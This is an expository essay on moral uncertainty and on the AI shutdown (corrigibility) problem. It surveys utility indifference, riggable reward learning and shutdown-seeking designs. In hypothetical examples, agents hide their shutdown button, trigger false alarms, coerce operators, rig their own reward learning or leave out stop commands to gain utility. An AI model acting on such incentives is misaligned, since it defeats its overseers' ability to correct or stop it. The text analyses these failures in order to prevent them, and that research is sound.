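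Hedden objects that under Lockhart's rule, no choice can matter more on one theory than on another. Andrew Sepielli asks why we should equalise the distance between the best and worst options rather than between the best option and the average one. MacAskill and colleagues add that equal ranges give far too much influence to theories that sort nearly every option into two classes, permitted and forbidden.

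In one example, Sophie has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and 99% in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad an option can be. The worst option on the utilitarian view forces 10 billion people to live in agony. A murderer is at Sophie's door, and a lie would save her family. If we scale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst possible options is the same on each, lying is as bad on the first theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the second. Sophie should then tell the truth, even if her credence in the first theory were one in a hundred million.

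Equalising variances reduces the influence of such theories, because options that all lie at the extremes are widely spread. In the opening example, U₁ has no option between top and bottom, while U₂ has C in the middle, so U₂ counts for slightly more than it does under equal ranges, which is enough for B to win. MacAskill and colleagues also give a geometrical argument, in which they treat a function's values as the coordinates of a point. A function that gives every option the same number can't affect any decision, so the distance to the nearest such function measures how much influence a function has. This distance is √66.7 = 8.16 for U₁ and √18 = 4.24 for U₂. The ratio is again 1.92, because the distance is proportional to the square root of the variance.

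Another argument for equal variances comes from the study of voting power. A tiny increase in credence in a theory would be expected to improve the decision by that theory's standards, and the expected improvement is the same for every theory only if their variances are equal.

Both arguments take the list of options as given. Suppose the agent finds that it can do B with its left hand or its right. Counting these as two options changes the variances to 18.75 and 6.19, which lowers k to 1.74, and the agent now takes A. MacAskill and colleagues reply that each option should have a size, which is divided among its versions when the option is split. If A, B and C each have size one third, the two versions of B can have a sixth each, and k stays at 1.92. This works, but the theories supply neither the sizes nor the exchange rate.

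The agent's choice also depends on options it would never take. C is no better than B on either function, but without C the variances are 25 and 9, so k is 1.67 and the agent takes A. We could avoid this by equalising the variances over all conceivable options, but nobody knows how to do that calculation. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the available options.

### Following the most probable theory

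When there are only two options of equal size, equalizing ranges and equalizing variances always give the same result. Both methods select the option that the more probable theory ranks higher, provided that neither theory ranks the options equally. Some philosophers, including Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, recommend following the most probable theory in every choice. Their rule needs no exchange rate, and a less probable theory can't determine the choice just because its stakes are enormous. Under this rule, the agent in the opening example takes A whatever the value of k.

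Hedden describes someone who is 51% confident that having an abortion would be slightly better than not having one, and 49% confident that it would be monstrous. A person who follows the most probable theory would ignore the second possibility. The example is a persuasive objection to following the most probable theory only if "slightly" and "monstrous" can be measured on one scale. Hedden doubts that they can, and a defender of the rule can raise the same doubt.

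A case from MacAskill and colleagues avoids this difficulty, because it uses only rankings.

| Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 35% | A, then B, then C |
| 34% | B, then C, then A |
| 31% | C, then B, then A |

The rule recommends A, although the theories that put A last have a combined credence of 65%. Its recommendation also depends on how we count theories. If we split U₁ into two versions that differ only on questions irrelevant to this choice, each might have a credence of 0.26. U₂, at 0.48, would then be the most probable theory, and the agent would switch to B.

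### Votes and bargains

A voting rule can use each theory's full ranking of the options, not just its top option. Under the Borda rule, an option's score on a theory is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and we average these scores across theories, weighted by our credence in each. B wins in the case above, with 0.68 against −0.08 for C and −0.6 for A. B also wins in the opening example, with 0.44 against 0.08 for A.

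MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. They reject methods based on head-to-head contests because raising one's credence in a theory can then change the winner to an option that the theory ranks lower. The Borda rule ignores the size of the differences between options, even when the theories include that information. Suppose one theory gives A, B and C the values 10, 9 and 0, and an equally probable one gives them 0, 90 and 100. B is almost the best option on both, but all three tie under the Borda rule.

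*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* questions whether anyone should take a theory seriously if it only ranks options. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't imply that the difference between giving $4,999 and bombing the school is larger than the difference between the two donations. The paper suggests that most theories do imply rough sizes for such differences, which we should represent with a range of numbers. Rules for combining these ranges may leave many options permissible.

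Instead of voting, we can imagine that each theory has a representative who negotiates on its behalf. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, adapted to give the representatives different weights, chooses the lottery that maximises the product of their gains, each raised to the power of its weight. Suppose both representatives get utility 0 if they fail to agree, and that q is the chance of A in a lottery between A and B. The product is

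(10q)^0.52 × (6(1 − q))^0.48.

The product is highest when q is 0.52, so the agent takes A with that probability and B otherwise. Doubling U₂ multiplies the product by the same factor for every q, so the best q stays the same. Over a series of decisions, the representatives could also trade, each giving way where its theory has less at stake.

Bargaining removes the need for k but makes the result depend on what happens if the talks fail. If the agent would then do C, U₂'s representative gets 3 without a deal, so its gain from the lottery is 6(1 − q) − 3, and the best q falls to 0.26. A moral theory, unlike a real negotiator, has no fallback of its own, so someone has to invent one. It may also seem odd to settle a serious moral question by lottery when the agent has more confidence in one of the answers.

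### Can one do without the comparison?

Jennifer Rose Carr has proposed leaving theories out of the calculation. The agent spreads her credence over hypotheses about how choiceworthy an option is, multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds up the results. She never has to compare one theory's units with another's. In the opening example, however, she would still have to decide whether B might be worth 6 or 12 on a scale where A might be worth 10. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* similarly objects that value comparisons need justification even when the agent isn't comparing theories. It argues that Carr's method can still work, but doesn't claim that the method removes this need.

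Hedden suggests that no exchange rate between the theories is necessary, because what a person ought to do doesn't depend on her uncertainty about basic moral truths, though it may depend on her uncertainty about ordinary facts. If U₁ is the true theory, she ought to take A, even if she is nearly certain of U₂. Hedden gives three tentative reasons. Basic moral truths may be knowable by reflection alone, so they are in principle available to her, unlike the contents of a pill bottle. Hedging between theories suggests that she cares about avoiding wrongness as such, rather than about honesty or other people's welfare, as a good person does. And someone who does terrible things because of sincere but false moral beliefs still seems blameworthy, whereas a doctor who had no way of knowing that the pills were poison does not.

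Alice could accept all this and still not know what to do with her £20. Hedden answers that she should keep thinking about morality, which may be good advice but doesn't settle what she should do if she has to decide today.

Podgorski argues that views like Hedden's also give wrong answers. An angel who knows what is good brings Heloise a box and truthfully tells her that opening it will do something very good. She knows from the squeal inside that it contains an animal, either an azzip or a buzzip. On theory A, releasing an azzip has value 1 and releasing a buzzip has value −2. On theory B, the values are reversed. Heloise thinks the two theories are equally likely, and therefore the two animals are too. If theory A is true and only her factual uncertainty counts, opening the box has expected value 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 and she should leave it shut, which is absurd. The calculation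 would be the same if a devil had truthfully promised something very bad.

Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, replies that the calculation omits Heloise's knowledge that the angel is trustworthy. Given what the angel told her, opening the box has value 1, and she doesn't need to know which animal is inside or which theory is true. On this reply, the example no longer counts against the sceptics, but they must let Heloise rely on being told that something is good. Robinson accepts that they then need a more precise account of what makes uncertainty relevant.

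### Who fixes the scale?

A designer who builds an agent with two candidate utility functions can decide how they compare and doesn't have to discover it. For example, she may want the agent to take A only if its credence in U₁ is above 0.75. A and B should then tie at a credence of 0.75, so 0.75 × 10 = 0.25 × 6k, and k is 5. Once k is set, the agent can compare any other options under the same two functions. This is Ross's method of working backwards from choices. It isn't circular here because the designer is specifying what her machine will do, though it would be for someone trying to find out what she ought to do.

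If the designer doesn't choose an exchange rate between utility functions, the numbers in the code will imply one anyway, and those numbers may have been chosen only because they were easy to type. A value learner with many candidate functions needs an exchange rate for each of them. These rates matter as long as the agent must act without knowing which function is its ideal target.

Alice has no designer. She can pick a number, but if the moral theories she is considering can be compared, her number may be wrong. If they can't, the number is only a policy for making decisions, and MacAskill and colleagues propose equal variances as such a policy. A designer who wants her machine to do what is morally right, but is unsure what that is, has the same problem. Her choice of k determines how the machine behaves, but it gives her no reason to think that k is correct.

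## When will an agent try to control the event its utility depends on?

When an agent can affect which of its utility functions applies, an exchange rate between them is no longer enough. The employee who took a sailing course partly to avoid a posting abroad is one example. The same is true of the coffee machine if it can influence whether anyone presses the switch that turns it from brewing to standing still.

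The designer wants the machine to stop on request, and to leave the request to people. It should keep the switch in working order without preventing anyone from pressing it or getting anyone to press it. This is the switch problem. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a version in which the switch is a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or shut it down, and they want a utility function under which:

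1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It creates new agents, or modifies itself, only in ways that preserve obedience to shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal utility function.

A simple machine never interferes with its button, because it can't think of doing so. A more capable one might disconnect the button, talk people out of pressing it, or hand its work to a second machine without a button. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

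*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a press, because it may be desirable for a machine to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. That seems right for honest warnings, but a utility function that rewards the machine for causing a press also rewards false alarms.

### What shutdown is worth

In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent acts, people press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they press it, the agent shuts down because its shutdown function assigns shutting down the highest utility. The agent's first action is harder to predict because it depends on how that utility compares with the utility of normal operation.

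Suppose normal operation has a utility of 10 for the coffee machine, and the probability that someone presses its shutdown button is 0.5. The machine can lower that probability to 0.1 by hiding the button behind the milk, or raise it to 0.9 by setting off a false alarm. Either action reduces brewing, which lowers the utility of normal operation to 9 but doesn't change the utility of shutdown.

| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Hide the button | Set off the alarm |
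|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

When shutdown is worth 0, hiding the button gives an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1, compared with 5 for not interfering. When shutdown is worth 20, the alarm gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, compared with 15 for not interfering. When shutdown is worth 10, neither action raises the agent's expected utility.

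Soares and colleagues prove both halves of this pattern in general, for actions that lower the value of normal operation. If such an action makes a press less likely, the agent prefers it to leaving the button alone when the value of shutdown is below some threshold (Theorem 1). If the action makes a press more likely, the agent prefers it when the value of shutdown is high enough (Theorem 2). For the coffee machine, the thresholds are 7.75 and 10.25, and it leaves the button alone if the value of shutdown is between them.

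That range narrows as the tricks reduce the agent's utility by less. If a trick reduces it by 0.01 instead of 1, the value of shutdown has to lie between about 9.98 and 10.003. A capable machine is likely to find tricks that lose it little utility, so its designer has to set the value of shutdown almost exactly right.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* derives these results, which depend little on the button itself, from the example of a gambler who will give up part of a prize to improve her odds of winning the larger one. If a coin toss decides whether she gets the red box or the blue box, and each contains $100, she has no reason to pay for better odds. Taking $10 out of the blue box to raise the chance of the red one to 75% would lower her expected winnings from $100 to $97.50.

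Setting the two values equal at the start isn't enough, because the value of normal operation changes. If the machine wins a catering contract and that value rises to 50, it has a reason to hide the button. If its grinder breaks and the value falls to 3, it has a reason to set off the alarm. The designer could add compensating terms that keep the two values equal as prospects change, but these terms create other problems.

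### Why not punish interference?

The designer could instead subtract utility whenever the machine interferes with the button. Soares and colleagues object that the machine would still have an incentive to avoid a press, so it would look for methods that the penalty doesn't count as interference. They think it unwise to build a machine that searches for such methods, even if the designer expects the search to fail.

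*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes an agent in a grid of squares that has to reach a target and must cross a square that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere in the grid disables these requests. With no added penalty or reward, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer penalises refusals, the agent makes a detour to press the button. If she rewards it for accepting requests, it crosses the square repeatedly to trigger more of them. She could also penalise the detour, but only because the example is simple enough for her to list every way of preventing a request.

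Hudson's remedy first lets the agent refuse requests without penalty. The agent can then keep running by refusing, so it has no reason to lose 1 point by hiding the button. To remove the reason for refusing, Hudson scores each action as if the agent would refuse every request, and adds a small bonus if it actually accepts them. For the coffee machine, brewing normally scores 10, while hiding the button or setting off the alarm scores 9. The machine therefore does best to brew normally, accept requests and collect the bonus. It must also care only about the score of its present action, since otherwise it might refuse a request to collect more scores later.

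Hudson claims that this meets every condition except the one about new agents, which requires an extension. A way of preventing requests that carries no penalty would still score 10, so whoever installs the button has to ensure that tampering with it carries at least a small penalty. Each score is calculated as if the machine will keep running, so the machine has no reason to prepare for a safe stop unless its normal goal rewards the preparation itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that, for a single step, ranking the agent's goals in strict order with its task last also meets every condition except the one about new agents.

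### Making shutdown the goal

Designers can also give shutdown a high value deliberately. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI system the single final goal of being shut down, and putting obstacles in its way. For example, its operators could keep the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer to open the safe once the system had done enough work. The system would have to do the work unless it learned to hack the lock, in which case it would open the safe and shut itself down, so the goal serves as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

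Shutdown also has an advantage over other modest goals, because a system that has shut down can't do anything further to make sure it has succeeded. A system whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips may go on making and counting them in case it has miscounted.

The main objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that an agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might do harm on purpose so that people will press it. Goldstein and Robinson also consider a milder version, in which the system is safe but useless because it keeps annoying people into shutting it down. They reply that designers can make honest work the easier route to shutdown. If a system that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures instead, its operators shut it down and change the arrangements for the next one. Operators might also respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the system too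 little computing power to act but delays the full shutdown it wants. This reply is convincing for disturbing pictures but less so for a system whose first attempt at coercion does serious damage, and Goldstein and Robinson allow that there may be no suitable arrangement for superintelligent systems.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) makes shutdown the system's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The system runs inside a deliberately weak sandbox (a closed computing environment), with a shutdown button just outside it and a much stronger sandbox around both. Each dangerous ability should give the system a quick way to reach the button. For example, if the designers are worried about the system gaining unrestricted web access, they can set up a public web page that shuts it down as soon as anyone visits the page.

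The plan then works only if the system becomes able to reach the button before it can coerce people. Conitzer lists other ways the plan could go wrong. The system might postpone shutdown while it rearranges the world to make sure it succeeds, or create other systems to check that it has really stopped. The operators might also strengthen the weak sandbox after every shutdown until the safety valve no longer works. Even if the plan succeeds, Goldstein and Robinson accept that the system may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so it isn't fully corrigible.

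### Riggable events and the wristband robot

A button press is an event that an agent may be able to influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define such events in terms of policies, which specify what the agent does after each possible history. An event is unriggable if its probability, given any history so far, is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. Otherwise it is riggable. Tomorrow's weather is unriggable for the coffee machine, which could read a forecast and change its estimate of the chance of rain but can't choose a policy that makes rain more likely.

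In one example of a riggable event, a robot works at a concert venue where half the customers are adults and half are too young to drink. The robot first works at the entrance, where it can give a customer a wristband marking him as an adult, refuse him one, or check his ID. If it judges a customer's age by sight, it is right only two times in three. A human then checks one customer in a hundred at random and corrects any mistake. Later the robot works at the bar.

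At the entrance, the robot loses 1 for each mistake that a human corrects and 1 each time it asks for ID. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Each set of rewards is sensible by itself. The entrance rewards alone would lead the robot to give wristbands to customers who look like adults, and the bar rewards alone would lead it to serve customers who have wristbands. When the designer adds the two together, the robot gives everyone a wristband, because doing so increases its later reward at the bar.

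| Policy at the entrance | Expected penalty | Expected reward at the bar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wristbands for those who look like adults | 1/300 | 1/2 | 149/300, or about 0.50 |
| Wristbands for everyone | 1/200 | 199/200 | 99/100 |

A larger penalty would help only if it were very large. With these numbers, the robot keeps giving wristbands to everyone until the penalty for a corrected mistake exceeds 249, and then it starts checking the ID of customers who look young. A designer who couldn't do this calculation would have to guess how large to make the penalty, so it is better to remove the robot's incentive to give out more wristbands.

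### Two repairs and their costs

Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual makes the bar reward depend instead on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. This is true only of adults, and of all of them, and nothing the robot does at the entrance can change it. The robot now gives wristbands and drinks to the customers it believes are adults. Checking everyone would be a poor policy because each check carries a penalty of 1, but the robot only has to work out what would have happened under that policy.

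The designer must therefore find a suitable default policy, and the robot needs a good enough model of the world to predict its results. People also lose a means of control, because the actual wristband no longer determines whether the customer gets a drink and matters only as evidence of his age. Someone who wanted to stop the robot from serving a drunken adult couldn't do so by removing his wristband. For the same reason, a coffee machine that followed what people would have done with the switch under some default policy might ignore what they actually did.

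Under the causal counterfactual repair, the robot's reward still depends on the real wristband, but only for customers a human checks. Serving a customer at the bar is worth 1 if the human found that he was an adult, −1 if the human found that he wasn't, and 0 if nobody checked him. Extra wristbands no longer bring extra reward, because an underage customer whom a human checks will lose his wristband anyway.

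At the bar, the robot usually doesn't know whether a human has checked the customer in front of it. But if the customer has a wristband, no human has found him to be underage, so serving him can bring a gain but not a loss. Serving a customer without a wristband can bring a loss but not a gain. The robot therefore serves everyone with a wristband and no one else, and it stops serving anyone whose wristband a human has removed.

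This works only if the robot can never rule out a check. If it watched the entrance and saw that no human had stopped a customer, serving him would be worth 0 to it whether or not he had a wristband. The designer also has to find checks that the robot can't influence and that are independent of what it does at the bar. Since humans check only one customer in a hundred, the bar reward shrinks to about a hundredth of its former size while the penalty for asking for ID stays the same, so the designer may need to rescale them.

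### When learning becomes steering

A value learner has a similar problem if it can influence the evidence about its utility function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child choosing between becoming a banker and a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. If the answer is "banker", the right reward function is R_B, which is easy to satisfy and yields 10. If it is "doctor", the right reward function is R_D, which yields only 1.

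Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine how likely each reward function is to be right, and the agent only learns about these facts. A process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighted by probability, is the same for every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. The child's process can be uninfluenceable, unriggable but influenceable, or riggable, depending on what the parents would say.

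| The parents' answers | The learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child learns a fact by asking either of them. If their answers are independent, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so it can't make that answer more likely. But if they happen to disagree, the right career depends on whom the child asks, and no fact about the world determines it beforehand. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

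An unriggable process can still lead to bad behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function still has probability one half, but the program reverses the reward anyway because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

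Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible environments, that gives the same expected reward function after every history. When the parents' answers are independent, the right reward function can be defined as 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D if both would say "banker", 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B if both would say "doctor", and the average of R_B and R_D if they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", the child still thinks the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the two remaining functions average to R_B, as before. The equivalent process also leads to the same behaviour, so the chess program would still reverse its reward. An uninfluenceable process therefore guarantees that the agent is learning facts, but not that they are the facts the designer intended.

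With a riggable process, the agent may even choose an action that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother costs 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 if it asks the father. Yet asking the father is better under both functions, by 10 to 9 under R_B and by 1 to 0 under R_D. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a sure loss of this kind. For every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy accept one.

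They then trained agents in a small grid containing both parents, some money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1, and the father stood closer than the mother. The ordinary learner accepted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. If it asked neither, it gave each function a weight of one half. The counterfactual learner treated the right function as the one it would have learned by going straight to the mother. By that standard, the best policies earned the following rewards.

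| The parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its reward | The counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father and does as he says | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the top row, the ordinary learner already knows what the mother will say, but her answer doesn't count until the learner hears it. When both parents would say "doctor", the learner avoids asking, because the money is worth half of 10 until it gets an answer and nothing afterwards. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem about free information, because asking changes which function is right here.

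The counterfactual learner applies the policy counterfactual to learning. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with an envelope. An agent can't influence a reward function that someone wrote down and sealed in the envelope an hour ago. If its reward function is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If its reward function is whatever the envelope would have contained if nobody had turned the agent on, the agent can still write a note, but the note is not evidence of what that reward function is.

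This protection makes the agent harder to correct later. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will "almost certainly be riggable". The designers of an unriggable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

### Ignoring one route to the reward

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the counterfactual approach to other things that an agent shouldn't use as a means. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent chooses the action with the best effect on its reward, ignoring any effect that passes through the delicate part. It does this by evaluating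 each action as if the delicate part would develop the way it does under some default.

In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1, and the short path would give 10, but a man is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and collects the 10. An agent that treats his position as delicate calculates as if he will stay where he is, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, this agent starts from the new situation and takes the short path.

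An agent can still influence something after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method in a simulation of a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. Their method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop the drift. Even random recommendations caused some. How much of the drift counts as the system's influence depends on the baseline. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses as its baseline how people's preferences would have changed if the system had done nothing.

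## Can compensation make an agent indifferent to a change of utility function?

A counterfactual repair stops an agent from steering an event by making the agent's reward depend on something else, so the people who control the real event can lose control of the agent. Utility indifference keeps the agent's reward tied to the real event, such as a button press. If someone presses the button, the agent gets a compensating term, so it expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. Stuart Armstrong proposed this method in 2010 as a way to control a machine clever enough to plan around its off button.

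Compensation changes the machine's utilities without changing its beliefs. A designer could instead try to make the machine believe that nobody will ever press the button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives two reasons not to: that idea is hard to define in basic terms, and nobody can predict what a powerful machine would do with a false belief.

### The compensating term

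Soares and colleagues build the idea into their model of the shutdown button. Let a be the agent's first action, before any press, U_N its normal utility function and U_S its shutdown function. The agent gets U_N if nobody presses and U_S + f(a) if someone does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first part of the compensation gives the agent the utility it could have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down.

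It takes only a few lines to show what this does. Write V(a) for E[U_N | no press, a]. If nobody presses, the agent expects V(a). If someone presses, it expects

E[U_S | press, a] + f(a) = E[U_S | press, a] + V(a) − E[U_S | press, a] = V(a).

So if p(a) is the probability of a press after action a,

EU(a) = p(a)·V(a) + (1 − p(a))·V(a) = V(a).

The probability of a press no longer affects how the agent ranks its actions. The agent always prefers the action with the higher V(a) (Soares and colleagues' Theorem 4), and it won't give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely. For the coffee machine, leaving the button alone is now worth 10, while hiding it or setting off the false alarm is worth 9, whatever value the designer gave to shutdown.

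By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a normal agent would if it were sure nobody would press the button. It still shuts down after a press (Theorem 3), because f(a) is fixed by then, and adding a constant to U_S doesn't change which final action is best. This also keeps the definition of f(a) from being circular, because we can work out what the agent will do after a press, and so what it expects from U_S, without knowing f(a).

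The designer also doesn't have to choose a scale or offset for the shutdown function, because f(a) cancels the change if she adds 50 to U_S or multiplies it by ten. This is convenient, but it means that U_S has no influence on the agent until someone presses the button.

### A small gain now against a disaster later

Suppose the coffee machine is writing software for a row of automatic grinders. Leaving out the stop command saves a little work and raises the machine's normal utility from 10 to 10.01. But if someone then presses the shutdown button, the grinders will keep running and burn down the kitchen, which lowers the utility of shutdown by 1,000.

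| | Software with a stop command | Software without one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 10 | 10.01 |
| Shutdown utility if someone presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensating term | 10 | 1,010.01 |
| Total if someone presses | 10 | 10.01 |

The machine leaves the command out. By Theorem 6, it would do so however small the gain and however large the damage. Making U_S punish the fire more severely would only increase the compensation. The same reasoning also applies if the machine is rewriting its own code and the shutdown routine is a slight nuisance.

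Arbital's *Utility indifference* traces the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, which lets an agent raise its own compensation by lowering the utility it expects under U_S. The agent could be made to ignore future increases by having it judge everything by today's value of the compensation. But it would then disapprove of its future self for using a different value, and its plans would be inconsistent over time.

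Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's own version of the method avoids this failure, but Armstrong is less sure. In his version, the agent pursues a utility function u until a signal switches it to v. A random device almost always lets the signal through but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. The agent's compensation is the utility it would have expected under u if the device had blocked the signal. Armstrong concedes that this agent, too, will sacrifice anything it may value later for a slight gain now. He calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", but says it may be undesirable.

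He is right that the problem is inherent. An agent that pursues its normal goal exactly as though no press were coming can't also spend time and effort preparing for one. Soares and colleagues likewise find that their condition about new agents conflicts with the requirement that the agent otherwise pursue U_N, and they ask how much an agent should be willing to give up to stay obedient. There has to be a limit, because otherwise the agent might use up everything it had on repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

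An agent that ignores a coming change of goal also makes odd plans. In Armstrong's example, an agent can gain some u now or more u later, and it waits even though its utility function will change to v before then. Similarly, a coffee machine that could make three cups today, or five tomorrow if it let the beans rest, would save the beans even if it knew that someone would turn it into a tea machine overnight.

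The agent also has no reason to keep the compensating term. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that it would expect neither a gain nor a loss from deleting the term, and they suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount to give the agent a small incentive to keep it. Their example of a wristband robot shows how small this incentive must be. If the robot is fully compensated when it moves from the entrance to the bar, giving wristbands only to customers who look like adults is worth −1/300 and giving them to everyone is worth −1/200, so it stops handing out extra ones. If the designer lets it keep more than a fraction of about 0.0034 of the bar reward, the extra drinks are again worth more than the penalties.

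### The coin and the arm

Now suppose the coffee machine's normal utility is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The machine can just watch the toss, or it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

| Plan | Chance of heads if nothing presses the button | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the toss | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| Build the arm | 1 | 1 × 10 = 10 |

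Once the arm is in place, the button stays up only if the coin lands heads. V(a) counts only the cases without a press, so building the arm raises it from 5 to 10, and the machine builds it. The coin still lands tails half the time, and when it does, the machine shuts down and gets compensation for the heads it would have seen if nothing had pressed the button.

The same method works for any gamble that is unlikely to pay off. A machine with a lottery ticket could arrange for its button to be pressed unless the ticket wins, and it would then value its position as highly as the prize. If an arm already presses the button on heads, the machine will want to remove it. Soares and colleagues add that a machine which can't reach its button could get the same result by committing itself to doing damage whenever things go badly. It would also have a reason to change operators who tend to shut it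 down when it gets what it regards as good news. The compensation was meant to remove the incentives to cause or prevent a press, but in these cases it creates both.

Soares and colleagues compare this with managing the news, the mistake of a patient who cancels her hospital appointment. Their theorem that the machine won't give anything up to change the probability of a press still holds, but the machine will give something up to connect the press with the coin.

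Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the simpler case of an unriggable event, meaning one the agent cannot affect. They compare an agent convinced that a coin can't land heads with one that gets the same fixed reward whenever it does. Both will bet on tails at any odds, the first because it expects to win and the second because it has nothing to lose on heads. They prove that the two agents behave alike whenever the event is unriggable. If the press were unriggable, ignoring it would only lead the coffee machine to make bad bets. With an arm, the machine can affect the press and so choose which cases to ignore.

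### Fixing the probability of a press

Instead of compensating the agent, a designer could have it treat the probability of a press as fixed. In Arbital's version, an agent that acts as though a press had a probability of 0.25 gives each action the value

0.75·E[U_N | no press, a] + 0.25·E[U_S | press, a].

The agent gains nothing by changing the real probability, because it isn't in the formula. The offset between the two functions is harmless for the same reason. The scale still matters, so the designer has to choose one, but the shutdown function now has some influence. If the machine left out the grinders' stop command, it would gain 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075 and lose 0.25 × 1,000 = 250, so it includes the command.

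The agent can still manage the news, though, by controlling what the absence of a press implies. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent's normal utility is 100 if the asteroid misses and 0 if it hits, and shutdown is worth 0 in either case. If the agent does nothing about the button, its formula gives 0.75 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.75. If it commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, the absence of a press implies that the asteroid missed, and the formula gives 0.75 × 100 = 75. The agent behaves as if its commitment had cut the chance of an impact to 25%.

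Arbital credits Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor with a proposal for replacing the arbitrary figure of 0.25. In the simple form it considers first, the agent treats the probability of a press as fixed at some value, and looks for an action that is best given that value and also makes it correct. The asteroid example shows that there may be no such action. If the agent fixes the probability at 10%, pressing the button only on an impact seems to cut the chance of an impact to 10%, but the button would actually be pressed 99% of the time. If the agent fixes it at 99% instead, pressing only if the asteroid misses seems best, which makes the true probability 1%. At 1%, pressing only on an impact seems best again, and the cycle repeats.

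Olah and Taylor's actual proposal treats the press as an intervention. The agent asks what would happen if something from outside set the button to pressed or unpressed, regardless of its usual causes. The button's state then no longer depends on the coin. When the button is set to unpressed, the coin has an even chance of landing heads with or without the arm, so the machine gains nothing from the arm. Soares and colleagues also thought that counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, but they expected the problem of the missing stop command to be harder. That problem remains if the designer uses interventions to calculate the compensating term, because the shutdown utility still cancels. It goes away only if she gives the shutdown function its own weight.

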